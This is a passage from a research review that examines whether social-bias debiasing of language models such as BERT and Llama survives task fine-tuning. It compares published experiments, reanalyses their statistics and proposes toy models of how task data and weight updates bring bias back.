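The closest comparable experiment is in the 2024 study of task-agnostic debiasing by Liu and colleagues. They fine-tuned BERT on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples from each of three datasets: MNLI, the similar SNLI, and Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Smaller training sets left the model with less bias, in line with the 2021 result. However, their largest training set was the same size as the smallest one Lauscher and colleagues used, and they measured bias with StereoSet, an intrinsic measure, so joining the two sets of results into one curve from 100 to 200,000 examples would make little sense.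 Liu and colleagues also drew their samples only from sentences without female words, which makes the training data unusually one-sided.

The same study also has results with samples that are less artificial. The debiased BERT had a StereoSet score of 53.20 before task training. The score rose to 54.53 after training on STS-B and to 54.78 after training on 20,000 biographies from Bias in Bios. The second dataset is more than three times as large as the first, but bias increased only slightly more (1.58 points instead of 1.33), so size is not the only thing that matters, at least on this score.

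Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, varied the length of training instead. They saved copies of BERT Base and RoBERTa Large every 500 updates, up to 5,500, and measured extrinsic bias in each. Bias rose during training on all three of their tasks, and the benefit of debiasing gradually shrank. This supports the idea that debiasing fades, and extends it to a second model and to debiasing methods other than CDA. But they trained every model on the full dataset for its task, so the study did not test the effect of dataset size.

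Kaneko and colleagues compared tasks of different sizes. Debiasing usually reduced bias on STS-B, but often increased it on Bias in Bios and MNLI, which had about 251,000 and 393,000 training examples. They suggest that debiased models change less on STS-B because the dataset is so small. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on comparing unlike tasks, which Lauscher and colleagues had tried to avoid.

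Holtermann and two co-authors, one of them Lauscher, followed up the debiasing half of the 2021 work. They applied debiasing adapters to BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and the conversational model DialoGPT, and confirmed that the adapters reduce bias against Muslims and queer people. Their four research questions cover training on argumentative text, the adapters themselves, ways of combining them, and task performance, but not how the effect changes with the size of the task dataset.

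More recently, Felkner, Lim and May (2025) looked at many more models in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*. They took nine models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, each in its original form and in two versions debiased with extra training on news or tweets about LGBTQ+ people, and trained them all on the complete MNLI dataset for four epochs. They then gave the models pairs of premises such as "They are transgender" and "They are cis", each followed by the hypothesis "They are overly sensitive". Their main score is the percentage of cases in which the first premise makes entailment more probable than the second does. The ideal is 50%.

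Before task training, 17 of the 18 debiased versions were closer than their originals to the ideal on a score based on word probabilities. After MNLI training, only 10 were closer on the inference score, barely more than expected by chance. Widespread fairness forgetting could explain this difference, but the two scores measure different things, so debiasing may never have had much effect on these models' inferences. Felkner and colleagues also trained each model only once and at a single size.

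## Studies that disagree on whether debiasing survives task training

Studies disagree on whether debiasing a model before task training makes the final model fairer. Webster et al., Jin et al. and Arzaghi et al. report that it does. Steed, Panda et al. (*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, 2022), Kaneko et al., and Baksi, Singh and Joshi (*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, 2024) report that it does little and that the task data matter more. The disagreement is smaller than it looks from the titles, because researchers on both sides mostly got the same result when they used the same task.

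### Similarity ratings and hate speech

The STS-B result from Webster and colleagues is strong evidence that debiasing survives task training. CDA worked on both BERT Large and ALBERT Large. In ALBERT Large, it lowered the correlation between the model's ratings and the share of women in an occupation from 0.64 to 0.20, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. They also tried raising dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, expecting it to disrupt the links that a model forms between words in a sentence. This reduced BERT Large's correlation from 0.56 to 0.43, much less than CDA did.

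Their other two tasks offer less support. In coreference resolution, CDA lowered the correlation from 0.37 to 0.25 and dropout lowered it to 0.10. But the researchers kept BERT frozen and trained only a small network on its output, so task training could not undo the debiasing.

They did train the whole model on Bias in Bios, and debiasing didn't help there. They measured how steeply an occupation's gap between women and men rose with its share of women. The slope was 0.29 for ordinary BERT Large, 0.29 with dropout and 0.32 with CDA. At 0.29, moving from an occupation with 10% women to one with 90% shifts the gap by 23 percentage points in women's favour. Debiasing didn't improve ALBERT either. It therefore worked on only one of the two tasks, and that one result was the basis for hoping that a model could be debiased once for every later task.

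Jin and colleagues debias on a labelled task instead of on general text:

1. They fine-tune RoBERTa Base on an "upstream" task, with an extra term in the training loss that discourages bias.
2. They discard the output layer and keep the encoder, which is the rest of the model.
3. They add a new output layer and fine-tune everything on a "downstream" task, with no further debiasing.

They added two kinds of term to the training loss. Explanation regularisation penalises the model when deleting a group word such as "Muslim" would change its prediction a lot. Adversarial debiasing trains a second classifier to predict a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from the encoder's output, and trains the encoder to make that classifier fail.

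Hate-speech detectors often flag harmless sentences that name a group. To measure this, the researchers used template sentences and added up how far the false positive rate for each group word departed from the overall rate. Two of their datasets come from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. In all of these results, lower is fairer:

| Upstream task → downstream task | Bias score | No upstream training | Upstream training without debiasing | Upstream training with debiasing |
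|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gab → other half | False positive differences | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 |
| Stormfront → Gab | False positive differences | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | False positive differences | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Half of Bias in Bios → other half | Gap between men and women | 13.8 | 12.6 | 12.0 |
| Bias in Bios → coreference | Gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped items | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

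The last two columns give the fairness advantage, because both models had the same upstream task and differ only in debiasing. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* similarly notes that debiasing tests commonly compare a debiased model with the original pretrained one, so they can't separate the effect of debiasing from that of extra training.

The measured effect of debiasing depends on which model the debiased one is compared with. From Stormfront to Gab, the score fell by 7.8 points, but upstream training without debiasing accounts for 6.0 of them. The remaining 1.8 points are less than the debiased model's standard deviation between runs (3.3). Within Gab, debiasing accounts for 7.7 points of the 11.5-point drop. On coreference, the debiased model was less biased than the model with ordinary upstream training but more biased than one with no upstream training.

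Debiasing sometimes carried over from one dataset to another. In one test, Jin and colleagues debiased a toxicity detector on one set of tweets, fine-tuned it on another and tested it on tweets in African American English, all of which they treated as harmless. It classified 81.2% of them correctly, compared with 79.0% without the debiasing. Debiasing one upstream model for three kinds of bias was much less reliable. With one combination of methods, five of six runs failed to learn the coreference task properly.

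Jin and colleagues also examined why debiasing might last. In their hate-speech models, group words had little influence on predictions after debiasing. The gradient of that influence was also small, so a small change in the weights would barely alter it, at least early in task training. Both the influence and its gradient stayed low throughout downstream fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues describe the debiasing effect as partially preserved, and they found that directly debiasing the downstream model usually worked better.

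### Unlearning before financial predictions

Arzaghi and colleagues used newer and larger models: Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters), Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) and Gemma-2 (2 billion). They trained each model on questions such as "Who are wealthy?" Two terms in the loss lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer ("men") and raised that of its opposite ("women"). A third penalised any gap between the two probabilities, to keep the bias from reversing, and a fourth kept answers to unrelated questions close to the original model's.

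The models then predicted employment from 22,835 census records, income from 48,842 records and credit risk from 1,000. The researchers turned each record into text, such as "hours-per-week is 46. sex is male." They either froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings, or fine-tuned the model with LoRA to answer yes or no. They repeated both methods with CDA on the task data, adding a copy of every record with the sex changed.

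These are the demographic parity gaps for employment before and after unlearning, where 0 is ideal:

| Model | Frozen | Frozen, with CDA | LoRA | LoRA, with CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.084 → 0.071 | 0.080 → 0.014 | 0.051 → 0.045 | 0.049 → 0.050 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.071 → 0.054 | 0.061 → 0.014 | 0.047 → 0.039 | 0.043 → 0.039 |
| Phi-3 | 0.075 → 0.063 | 0.073 → 0.016 | 0.075 → 0.073 | 0.074 → 0.074 |

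The paper's headline result is an 82% reduction in the gap for Llama-3.1, from 0.080 without unlearning to 0.014 with it. The model was frozen, and both versions had CDA on the task data. Without CDA, unlearning reduced the gap by only 15%. After LoRA fine-tuning with CDA, the unlearned model had a gap of 0.050 and the ordinary model 0.049, so unlearning no longer gave an advantage. The best result after LoRA without CDA was a 17% reduction for Gemma-2, from 0.047 to 0.039.

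In the Llama-3.1 results with CDA, LoRA fine-tuning made the ordinary model fairer and the unlearned model less fair, until the two were equally fair. This looks like fairness forgetting, but the training may not be the only cause, because the two setups also produce their answers differently. One uses a separate classifier, and the other uses the model's own yes-or-no answer.

Other scores show more clearly whether debiasing survives. Without CDA, unlearning reduced the equality-of-odds gap for employment by 0.010 to 0.026 in the frozen models and by 0.010 to 0.030 in the LoRA models. For income, it reduced the demographic parity gap by at most 0.003 in the frozen models and by 0.005 to 0.011 in the LoRA models. Forgetting can't explain the small benefit on income, because the benefit was even smaller in the frozen models, which could not forget.

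Some results on credit risk got worse. After LoRA fine-tuning without CDA, Llama-3.1's parity gap rose from 0.050 to 0.118 with unlearning, and its equality-of-odds gap rose from 0.130 to 0.240. The parity gap fell for Gemma-2 (0.107 to 0.078) and Phi-3 (0.138 to 0.070). With only 1,000 records, chance could explain a lot of this. Suppose each test set had 140 men and 60 women, and the model approved 70% of each group. The difference between their approval rates would have a standard error of

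√(0.7 × 0.3 / 140 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 60) ≈ 0.07

which is as large as the changes in question. Averaging over three splits of the data, as the researchers did, would reduce it to about 0.04 at best. They give no standard deviations for any of the three tasks, so it is hard to know which of the smaller differences are real.

The reported 94.9% reduction in intrinsic bias is for Phi-3 on questions about poverty, where the gap between its two answers fell from 0.565 to 0.029. But the answer probabilities in the same table (0.709 and 0.291) give a starting gap of 0.418, which makes the reduction 93%. On questions about wealth, the listed probabilities give a gap that rose from 0.012 to 0.144, although the paper reports a fall from 0.358.

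### The bias transfer hypothesis

Steed and colleagues tested what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over into harmful behaviour on a task after fine-tuning. If this is right, changing the pretrained model's bias should change the fine-tuned model's bias.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa Base on two datasets. One was a version of Bias in Bios with over 400,000 biographies, from which they removed the pronouns, and the other had about 130,000 Wikipedia discussion comments labelled for toxicity. Before fine-tuning, they altered the model in one of three ways:

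- They added random noise to its word embeddings.
- They replaced all its pretrained weights with random ones.
- They applied SentDebias, which estimates the directions in the embeddings that encode gender and subtracts them. They used this only for the biographies, and at many strengths.

SentDebias reduced the model's preference for "he" or "she" next to occupations, as intended, but it barely affected the classifier. At every debiasing strength, the classifier was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography. Across occupations, the disparities after the strongest debiasing correlated at 0.96 with those of the untreated model. A model with no pretraining showed nearly the same pattern of disparities on the biographies (a correlation of 0.93), which is good evidence that the task data alone can produce them.

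The researchers then used a regression to compare the two possible sources of bias:

log(TPR for "she" / TPR for "he") = β₀ + β₁ × (pretrained model's preference for "she") + β₂ × (share of "she" biographies in the task data) + template effects

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier identifies correctly. If the pretrained model were the main source of bias, β₁ should be positive and larger than β₂. For the unaltered RoBERTa, β₁ was −0.068 and β₂ was 0.485. Adding the share of "she" biographies to the regression raised the variance explained from 3% to 50%.

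The regression is weaker evidence than it looks. For the unaltered model, it has 140 rows but only 28 occupations, because each occupation appears in five templates with the same outcome. Treating the rows as independent probably makes the standard errors too small. The share of women in the task data also tends to match the stereotypes in the pretraining data, as Steed and colleagues acknowledge, so β₂ may include some of the effect of pretraining.

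When the researchers balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation in the task data, the disparities hardly changed (a correlation of 0.94 with the originals), contrary to what one would expect from the regression. They suggest that much of the bias is in the surrounding sentences, which balancing the counts leaves unchanged.

The results on toxic comments are more consistent with bias transfer. In the unaltered model, a 0.1 increase in the pretrained model's negative sentiment towards a group was associated with a rise of about 6% in false positives, as was a 10-point increase in the share of the group's mentions that were toxic. Across all the pretrained versions, the figures were 3.7% and 6.3% respectively. Deleting every comment that mentioned one of 50 identity terms hardly changed the pattern of bias in a pretrained model (a correlation of 0.93), but in a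 model with no pretraining the correlation fell to 0.09.

So at least some pretrained bias survived training on a large task dataset, which makes it harder to argue that task training simply overwrites whatever came before. The associations that debiasing creates might still be less durable, since they come from much shorter training.

Baksi and colleagues at Wells Fargo repeated much of this with BERT Base. They found that task bias changed little when they added noise to the embeddings or skipped pretraining, and that balancing the pronouns didn't help. Their results support the importance of task data, but they never applied a debiasing method to the pretrained model, so they didn't test whether debiasing survives task training.

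Their most useful addition concerns words that reveal gender indirectly. They searched BERT's embeddings for words close to "he" and "she", checked the list by hand and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. In pretrained BERT, this reduced the disparity for every occupation. Choosing the words by how far they lie along a gender direction in the embeddings gave similar results. If they also deleted the words from the test biographies, as seems likely, the classifier had less evidence of anyone's gender, so the disparities would shrink whether the stereotypes came from pretraining or from the task data.

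### Debiased models that relearn bias

Kaneko and colleagues tested debiasing methods on the widest range of models. They debiased each of seven versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT with CDA, dropout and a projection method that removes gender information from all layers. Intrinsic bias fell with all three methods, even in models whose extrinsic bias rose.

They present this as contradicting Jin and colleagues, who they say argued that fine-tuning leaves debiased models unaffected and tested only two datasets, both about gender stereotypes. In fact, Jin and colleagues used six datasets covering three kinds of bias and claimed only that debiasing partly survives. Steed and colleagues consider Jin and colleagues' work compatible with their own, because debiasing on an upstream task is itself a kind of fine-tuning and can overwrite some of the bias from pretraining.

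The rising bias in Kaneko and colleagues' training curves is not always fairness forgetting. In some cases the debiased model was already more biased than the ordinary one at the early checkpoints, so it had no fairness advantage to lose after that. Either the intrinsic debiasing never affected the model's behavior on the task, or its effect disappeared before the first measurement.

In recent work, Gandhi and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social bias, and that addressing the bias during fine-tuning is more practical than debiasing large models during pretraining.

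### Comparing the six studies

| Study | Change before task training | Size of task dataset | Encoder during task training | Extrinsic bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webster and colleagues | CDA or dropout in pretraining | 5,749 (STS-B); roughly 250,000 (biographies) | Updated; frozen for coreference | Link between model's ratings or errors and share of women |
| Jin and colleagues | Debiasing on an upstream task | About 4,000 to 128,000 in the classification tasks | Updated in main tests | False positive differences; gaps in accuracy |
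| Arzaghi and colleagues | Unlearning of gender stereotypes | 1,000 to 48,842 | Frozen, or LoRA | Demographic parity; equality of odds |
| Steed and colleagues | Noise, no pretraining or SentDebias | About 130,000 and over 400,000 | Updated | Ratios of true or false positive rates |
| Kaneko and colleagues | CDA, dropout or projection | 5,700 to 393,000 | Updated | STS-B, Bias in Bios and Bias-NLI gaps |
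| Baksi and colleagues | Noise or no pretraining | About 130,000 and over 400,000 | Updated | Ratios of true or false positive rates |

Whether debiasing helps after fine-tuning depends more on the task than on which group ran the study. Four of the studies tested a debiasing method on Bias in Bios and updated the encoder during fine-tuning, and none found a clear benefit. Webster and colleagues saw no improvement, Steed and colleagues saw almost no change, and Kaneko and colleagues mostly saw more bias. Jin and colleagues found a small improvement, from 12.6 to 12.0, but with three runs per model and a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference has a standard error of about 0.4. Although Webster and colleagues and Kaneko and colleagues disagree overall, both found that debiasing usually helps on STS-B.

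Dataset size is one possible reason, since Bias in Bios has over 40 times as many training examples as STS-B. Jin and colleagues also found that debiasing had a larger effect on half of the Gab data than on all of it. However, the smaller dataset came from the same source as the upstream one, so similarity between the tasks could explain the larger effect instead.

The tests also differ in how closely they match the debiasing. Webster and colleagues note that CDA helped most on tests that use the same list of gendered terms as CDA. STS-B compares sentences about "a man" and "a woman", the kind of words that CDA swaps. Bias in Bios uses real biographies, where gender can show in many other ways.

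Fairness also means different things on the two tasks. A model with no concept of gender would get a perfect score on the STS-B bias test but might still do badly on biographies. Suppose 80% of male surgeons and 60% of female surgeons mention operations in their biographies, because more of the women write about teaching. A classifier that looks only for operations would correctly identify 80% of the men and 60% of the women, a gap of 20 percentage points, without using gender. Removing gender associations would not close this gap. Webster and colleagues suggest that a model may instead need to encode differences in how people describe men and women.

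The studies also differ in how strongly they debias a model and where. Webster and colleagues pretrained a model from scratch on balanced text, Kaneko and colleagues trained finished models further on news commentary, and Steed and colleagues changed only the word embeddings. Stronger debiasing might last longer, but none of these groups varied both the amount of debiasing and the amount of task training.

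None of the six studies varies dataset size alone, as the 2021 MNLI experiment does. Training debiased and ordinary models on random subsets of Bias in Bios, starting with 5,749 biographies to match STS-B, would help separate the effect of size from that of the task. If the debiased model were fairer after training on the small subset but not on larger ones, the failures on this task would be fairness forgetting. If it were no fairer even on the small subset, size would not explain them. Kaneko and colleagues saved their first checkpoint too late to test this, after 500 updates. With batch sizes of 16 to 64, the model had by then processed 8,000 to 32,000 examples, more than the whole of STS-B.

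## How the amount and content of task data bring bias back

One explanation for fairness forgetting is that task data contain social associations of their own, which a model learns more reliably from more examples. Steed et al. and Kaneko et al. both pointed to biased task data when debiasing failed to help. If this is right, the size and content of the dataset should matter.

### A faint association in a growing dataset

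As an illustration, suppose a dataset has equal numbers of texts about men and women, and 51% of the texts about men have the label "competent", compared with 49% of those about women. With n texts in total, the standard error of the measured gap is about

√(0.25 / (n/2) + 0.25 / (n/2)) = 1/√n

With 1,000 texts, this is 3.2 percentage points, which is larger than the gap itself, and about a quarter of random samples would show women ahead. With 100,000 texts, it is 0.32 points, and practically every sample would show men ahead. A model can therefore easily learn the pattern from the large dataset, even though it is too faint to learn from the small one.

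This alone doesn't explain why bias would grow, because the average sample of 1,000 texts also has a gap of 2 points. The model's starting point matters too. Suppose a model begins with an expected gap and gives it as much weight as 10,000 examples:

final gap = (10,000 × starting gap + n × gap in the data) / (10,000 + n)

If a debiased model starts at 0 and a plain one at 10, the results in percentage points are:

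| Training examples | Debiased model's gap | Plain model's gap | Fairness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

Both models move towards the 2-point gap in the data, so the debiased model becomes more biased and the plain model becomes less biased. Real networks don't follow such a simple formula, and the relevant examples may be rare. If one text in 50 mentions both a gender and an occupation, a dataset of 100,000 texts has only 2,000 relevant ones, and the standard error rises back to 2.2 points.

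Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, analysed how such patterns get into datasets. They imagine a person who collects examples and rejects a fraction r of those in which a certain word appears with one of two labels. If the word was initially equally common with both labels, the other label's share of the remaining examples containing the word is 1/(2 − r). Rejecting 4% therefore raises that share from 50% to 51%. Collecting more data in the same way keeps the share at 51% but makes the imbalance easier to detect.

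They then tested every word in SNLI, the inference dataset, and found many faint but statistically significant links, such as between "to" and the neutral label. An ALBERT model trained on SNLI had learned them. When its input was a single word, words with strong links to a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 points more than words with weak links. The difference was only 2.2 points for a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset. This fits the explanation, although the two models also differ in other ways. A model could learn faint links between gender and labels in the same way.

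### Stereotypes in inference datasets

To create SNLI's sentence pairs, researchers showed crowd workers a photo's caption without the photo. For each caption, the workers wrote a new one that was definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences* (Rudinger, May and Van Durme, 2017) looked for words that workers used unusually often when the original caption mentioned a particular group. Gender stereotypes were the clearest, and they seemed especially strong in the neutral pairs, where captions about women led to "gossip" and "husbands", and captions about men led to "supervisors" and "engineers".

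Crowd workers also wrote the sentences in MNLI, the dataset from the 2021 experiment. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021) raises the same concern about both datasets.

However, stereotypes in neutral pairs shouldn't do much harm on Bias-NLI. A neutral pair with a man in the premise and an engineer in the hypothesis teaches the model that a man may or may not be an engineer, and "neutral" is the correct answer on that test. To make a model answer "contradiction" when the premise has a woman and the hypothesis a physician, the training data would need stereotypes in the contradiction pairs. SNLI has some signs of this. In its contradiction pairs, "gossip" and "wives" were among the ten words most associated with men, and "politics" was among the ten most associated with women, but none of these three associations was statistically significant.

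Newer datasets often contain text written by language models, and this text has similar problems. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the SNLI workers' instructions and had each write about 134,000 training pairs. The models associated women with baking, shopping and makeup, and men with sport, fighting and suits. In GPT-4's contradiction pairs, "suits" and "business" were among the top words for women. There were exceptions, such as Llama 2 and Mistral associating "woman" with "scientist" in entailment pairs. Links with race and age were mostly unclear.

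These studies show that natural language inference datasets contain stereotypes, but neither Rudinger and colleagues nor Proebsting and Poliak measured how much social bias a model learns from them.

### Varying dataset size and the share of female words

In 2024, Liu and colleagues varied the size and content of the task data for MNLI, SNLI and Jigsaw. When they varied the size from 100 to 10,000 examples, the lowest StereoSet scores were very close to the debiased model's score before task training. To vary the content, they kept the size at 10,000 and set the share of sentences with female words to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The scores fluctuated differently on the three datasets, and the debiased model's highest scores were around 55.

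The content series doesn't show much about stereotypes, because the share of female words is a poor measure of them. "She is a surgeon" and "She is a nurse" count the same, and a dataset with a female word in every sentence is as unusual as one with no female words. A more informative experiment would keep the number of gendered sentences constant and vary how many follow a stereotype.

The size series has a different problem. Every sample excluded female words, so larger samples also contained more one-sided text. Without a series of balanced samples for comparison, the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of imbalance.

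The amount of training grew as well. Liu and colleagues list a batch size of 64 and a maximum of 25 epochs, so 100 examples give at most 50 updates, while 10,000 give up to 3,925. After 50 updates, a model may still be very similar to the debiased model it started from, whatever the data contain.

### Is the debiased model's score a lower bound?

Liu and colleagues conclude from these results that a debiased model's bias score is an approximate lower bound on its score after fine-tuning on biased task data. For example, a model that scores 53.20 after debiasing would score about 53.20 or higher after fine-tuning. They describe the bound as empirical and don't claim to prove it.

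Their own measurements fit it, since the debiased BERT's score rose on all three tasks in their main experiments. But the scores closest to the bound came from the smallest samples, where little training had moved the model away from its starting point.

Task training can also lower the StereoSet score, as it did for the ordinary BERT on two of the three datasets. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the task data were less biased than the pretrained model. By the same reasoning, a debiased model's score should fall if the task data are less biased than the model, which could easily happen if the debiasing was weak. The bound then holds only when the data are more biased than the debiased model, a stronger condition than containing some bias.

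A loss of language ability could also move the scores closer to 50. Liu and colleagues dismissed this possibility because the correlation between the bias score and a language ability score was less than 1. That is a very weak check, since even a correlation of 0.9 would pass it.

It is probably safer to treat the debiased model's score as a rough guide to the best likely result on biased data. A developer who needs a guarantee would still have to test the fine-tuned model.

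### Mixing biased text into the training data

Two recent studies changed the share of biased text more directly, using larger models that had not been debiased. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,600 biographies. The model itself had written between 0% and 50% of these, mostly from prompts designed to introduce gender bias. At every share above zero, the model became better at identifying men's occupations and worse at identifying women's. The total number of biographies stayed the same, so dataset size can't explain the change.

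The number of men and women in the data may not explain it either. When the prompts left gender open, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for five of the six occupations, including software engineer. Steed and colleagues similarly found that balancing these numbers made little difference. How the biographies describe men and women may matter more.

Li and colleagues got the opposite result in a larger experiment, which trained GPT-4o-mini on 89,600 biographies, half of them synthetic. The model recommended higher salaries for women, lower salaries for men, and more women for hiring than it did without the synthetic data. They suggest that GPT-4o-mini's earlier training in fairness made it react differently to biased text. The two experiments differ in both model and size, so it is hard to know which difference caused the reversal.

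In *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) simulated three organisations training a shared model. In federated fine-tuning, each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own private data, and a central server combines the changes. Organisations with clean data used ordinary instructions and answers, and those with biased data used stereotyped answers about gender, race, religion and other characteristics.

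They measured bias with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, a similar test that compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones. These are the average distances from the ideal CrowS-Pairs score of 50 when the server simply averaged the changes (lower is fairer):

| Model | Before fine-tuning | All clean | One of three biased | Two of three biased | All biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 19.72 | 18.24 | 21.06 | 19.83 | 20.29 |
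| Mistral 7B | 18.91 | 17.75 | 19.79 | 18.89 | 18.87 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 17.04 | 16.67 | 18.82 | 18.19 | 17.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 15.46 | 14.35 | 17.52 | 16.89 | 17.31 |

Fine-tuning on clean data reduced bias in all four models, while a single biased organisation raised it above the original level. This supports the idea that content matters. The clean-data result is also another case of fine-tuning taking a model below its starting score.

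But in every row, one biased organisation produced a worse score than two or three, so more biased data did not mean more bias. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models struggle to reconcile the conflicting signals in partly biased data. The pattern could also be due to chance, since each figure averages only three runs and most of the differences are under two points. Yet the same condition came out worst in all four models, which would have a probability of about 4% if the three biased conditions were equivalent and the models independent.

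The same pattern appeared when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 with LoRA in the ordinary way, so combining the organisations' changes can't be the whole reason for it. The model scored 17.87 with clean data, 21.34 when a third of the data was biased and 20.84 when all of it was. A developer therefore shouldn't assume a small share of biased text will have a proportionally small effect.

### What balanced task data should do

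If biased task data cause the forgetting, balanced data should prevent it regardless of the size of the dataset. Under the earlier formula, a debiased model that starts with no gap and trains on data with no gap will still have no gap after 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

But the plain model would also become fairer, with its gap falling from 10 points to 0.9 after 100,000 balanced examples, so the debiased model's advantage would still shrink. This kind of forgetting is harmless because both models end up fair. A test of the explanation should therefore check whether the debiased model's own score gets worse, as well as whether its advantage shrinks. The plain model can't have caught up this way in the 2021 experiment, because ordinary BERT still did very badly on Bias-NLI after training on all of MNLI.

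The closest test of these predictions comes from image recognition. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, pretrained one model to recognise gender in photos of faces, and others to recognise traits such as hats. They then fine-tuned the models to detect different traits, using 16 to about 130,000 photos, and compared false positive rates for women and men.

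When fine-tuned on little data, the model pretrained on gender was usually more biased than a comparison model. The difference disappeared at around 512 photos for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Earrings are easier to detect and had a weaker link with gender in the data. So the advantage of less biased pretraining can disappear as fine-tuning data grow, and how quickly this happens depends on the task.

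Wang and Russakovsky also changed the balance of the fine-tuning data. In one test with 1,024 photos, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and the gap in false positive rates was 0.46. Raising the women's share to 30% cut the gap to 0.27 with no loss of accuracy, and raising it to 40% cut the gap to 0.05 with a small loss. With 128 photos, reducing bias took larger changes to the balance, as one would expect if a small dataset is less able to override pretraining.

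These results support the explanation, but Wang and Russakovsky caution that stereotypes may transfer differently from the simple correlations they studied. Text is also harder to balance than labelled photos, because gender can show in many words besides names and pronouns.

For language models, researchers could repeat the 2021 experiment with balanced versions of MNLI. Each sample would contain sentence pairs and copies of them with the gendered words swapped and the label unchanged. If the debiased model's Net Neutral score held steady up to 200,000 examples, biased task data would be the likely cause of the original decline. If the score fell just as quickly, something else must be responsible, possibly that the model relies more on word overlap, which swapping gendered words doesn't prevent, or that task training overwrites the debiased parameters regardless of any gender bias in the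 data.

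## What task training does to the debiased parameters

Task training could undo debiasing even if the task data contained no gender bias. Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce errors on the task, and the ordinary training loss has no term that preserves fairness. If a weight that holds part of the debiasing also helps the model tell entailment from contradiction, training moves it to whatever value reduces the task loss. If this explanation is right, the amount of forgetting depends on how far the weights move.

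### Examples and updates

An update is one adjustment of the weights, which the model makes after each batch of examples:

updates = examples × epochs / batch size

With a batch size of 32 and three epochs, 10,000 examples give about 940 updates and 200,000 give 18,750. Lauscher and colleagues increased the number of examples and the number of updates together.

The number of updates doesn't have to rise with the number of examples. At a batch size of 32, training for 60 epochs on 10,000 examples takes 18,750 updates, the same as three epochs on 200,000 examples. If overwriting causes the forgetting, both runs should remove about the same amount of debiasing. Increasing the batch size to 640 would cut the updates for the 200,000 examples to about 940, although developers often raise the learning rate for large batches, which makes each update bigger.

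### A toy model of overwriting

Suppose a number d measures how far debiasing has shifted a model from its pretrained stereotypes, so the plain model has d = 0 and the debiased model starts at d₀. Suppose also that the task loss contains a small term ½cd², which makes the loss slightly lower at d = 0. The reason could be unrelated to gender. For example, debiasing may have damaged some grammar stored in the same weights.

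The gradient of this term is cd. With a learning rate of η, each update therefore changes d to d − ηcd. Writing k for ηc, the shift after t updates is

d(t) = d₀(1 − k)^t

With an invented value of k = 0.0002, three epochs and a batch size of 32, the debiasing fades as follows:

| Training examples | Updates | Share of the shift that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 938 | 83% |
| 25,000 | 2,344 | 63% |
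| 100,000 | 9,375 | 15% |
| 200,000 | 18,750 | 2% |

The plain model stays at 0, so the debiased model's advantage disappears even though no training example needs to mention gender.

This decline is more gradual than the one in 2021, when much of the debiasing effect was gone by 25,000 examples and a small advantage then persisted. In a real network, a task affects some of the millions of weights more than others. If 80% of the shift decays with k = 0.001 and the task doesn't affect the other 20%, then 51% of the shift remains at 10,000 examples, 28% at 25,000 and 20% from 75,000 onwards. That is closer to the 2021 pattern, but a model with two adjustable values can fit many curves, so the match is weak evidence.

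If the task loss does not depend on d, then c is zero and the debiasing lasts through any number of updates. If the loss is independent of d only on average, and individual batches push d up or down at random, separate training runs would drift apart but their average would stay at d₀. In this model, long training therefore causes forgetting only if something pulls d consistently in one direction.

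Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each update, could provide such a pull. A debiasing adapter with smaller weights makes a smaller correction, which brings the model closer to ordinary BERT. But the effect is probably minor, because with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.1, each update shrinks the weights by two millionths of their value, which adds up to about 4% over 18,750 updates.

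*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites findings that fine-tuning on non-malicious data can weaken a model's safety training. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for debiasing, which would fine-tune a debiased model on task data free of social bias.

### Bias in individual attention heads

Liu and colleagues looked for overwriting in BERT's attention heads, which determine how much the model's processing of one word draws on each of the others. BERT Base has 144 heads, 12 in each layer. To estimate how much each head contributes to gender bias, they used causal mediation analysis, which Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) had adapted to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*.

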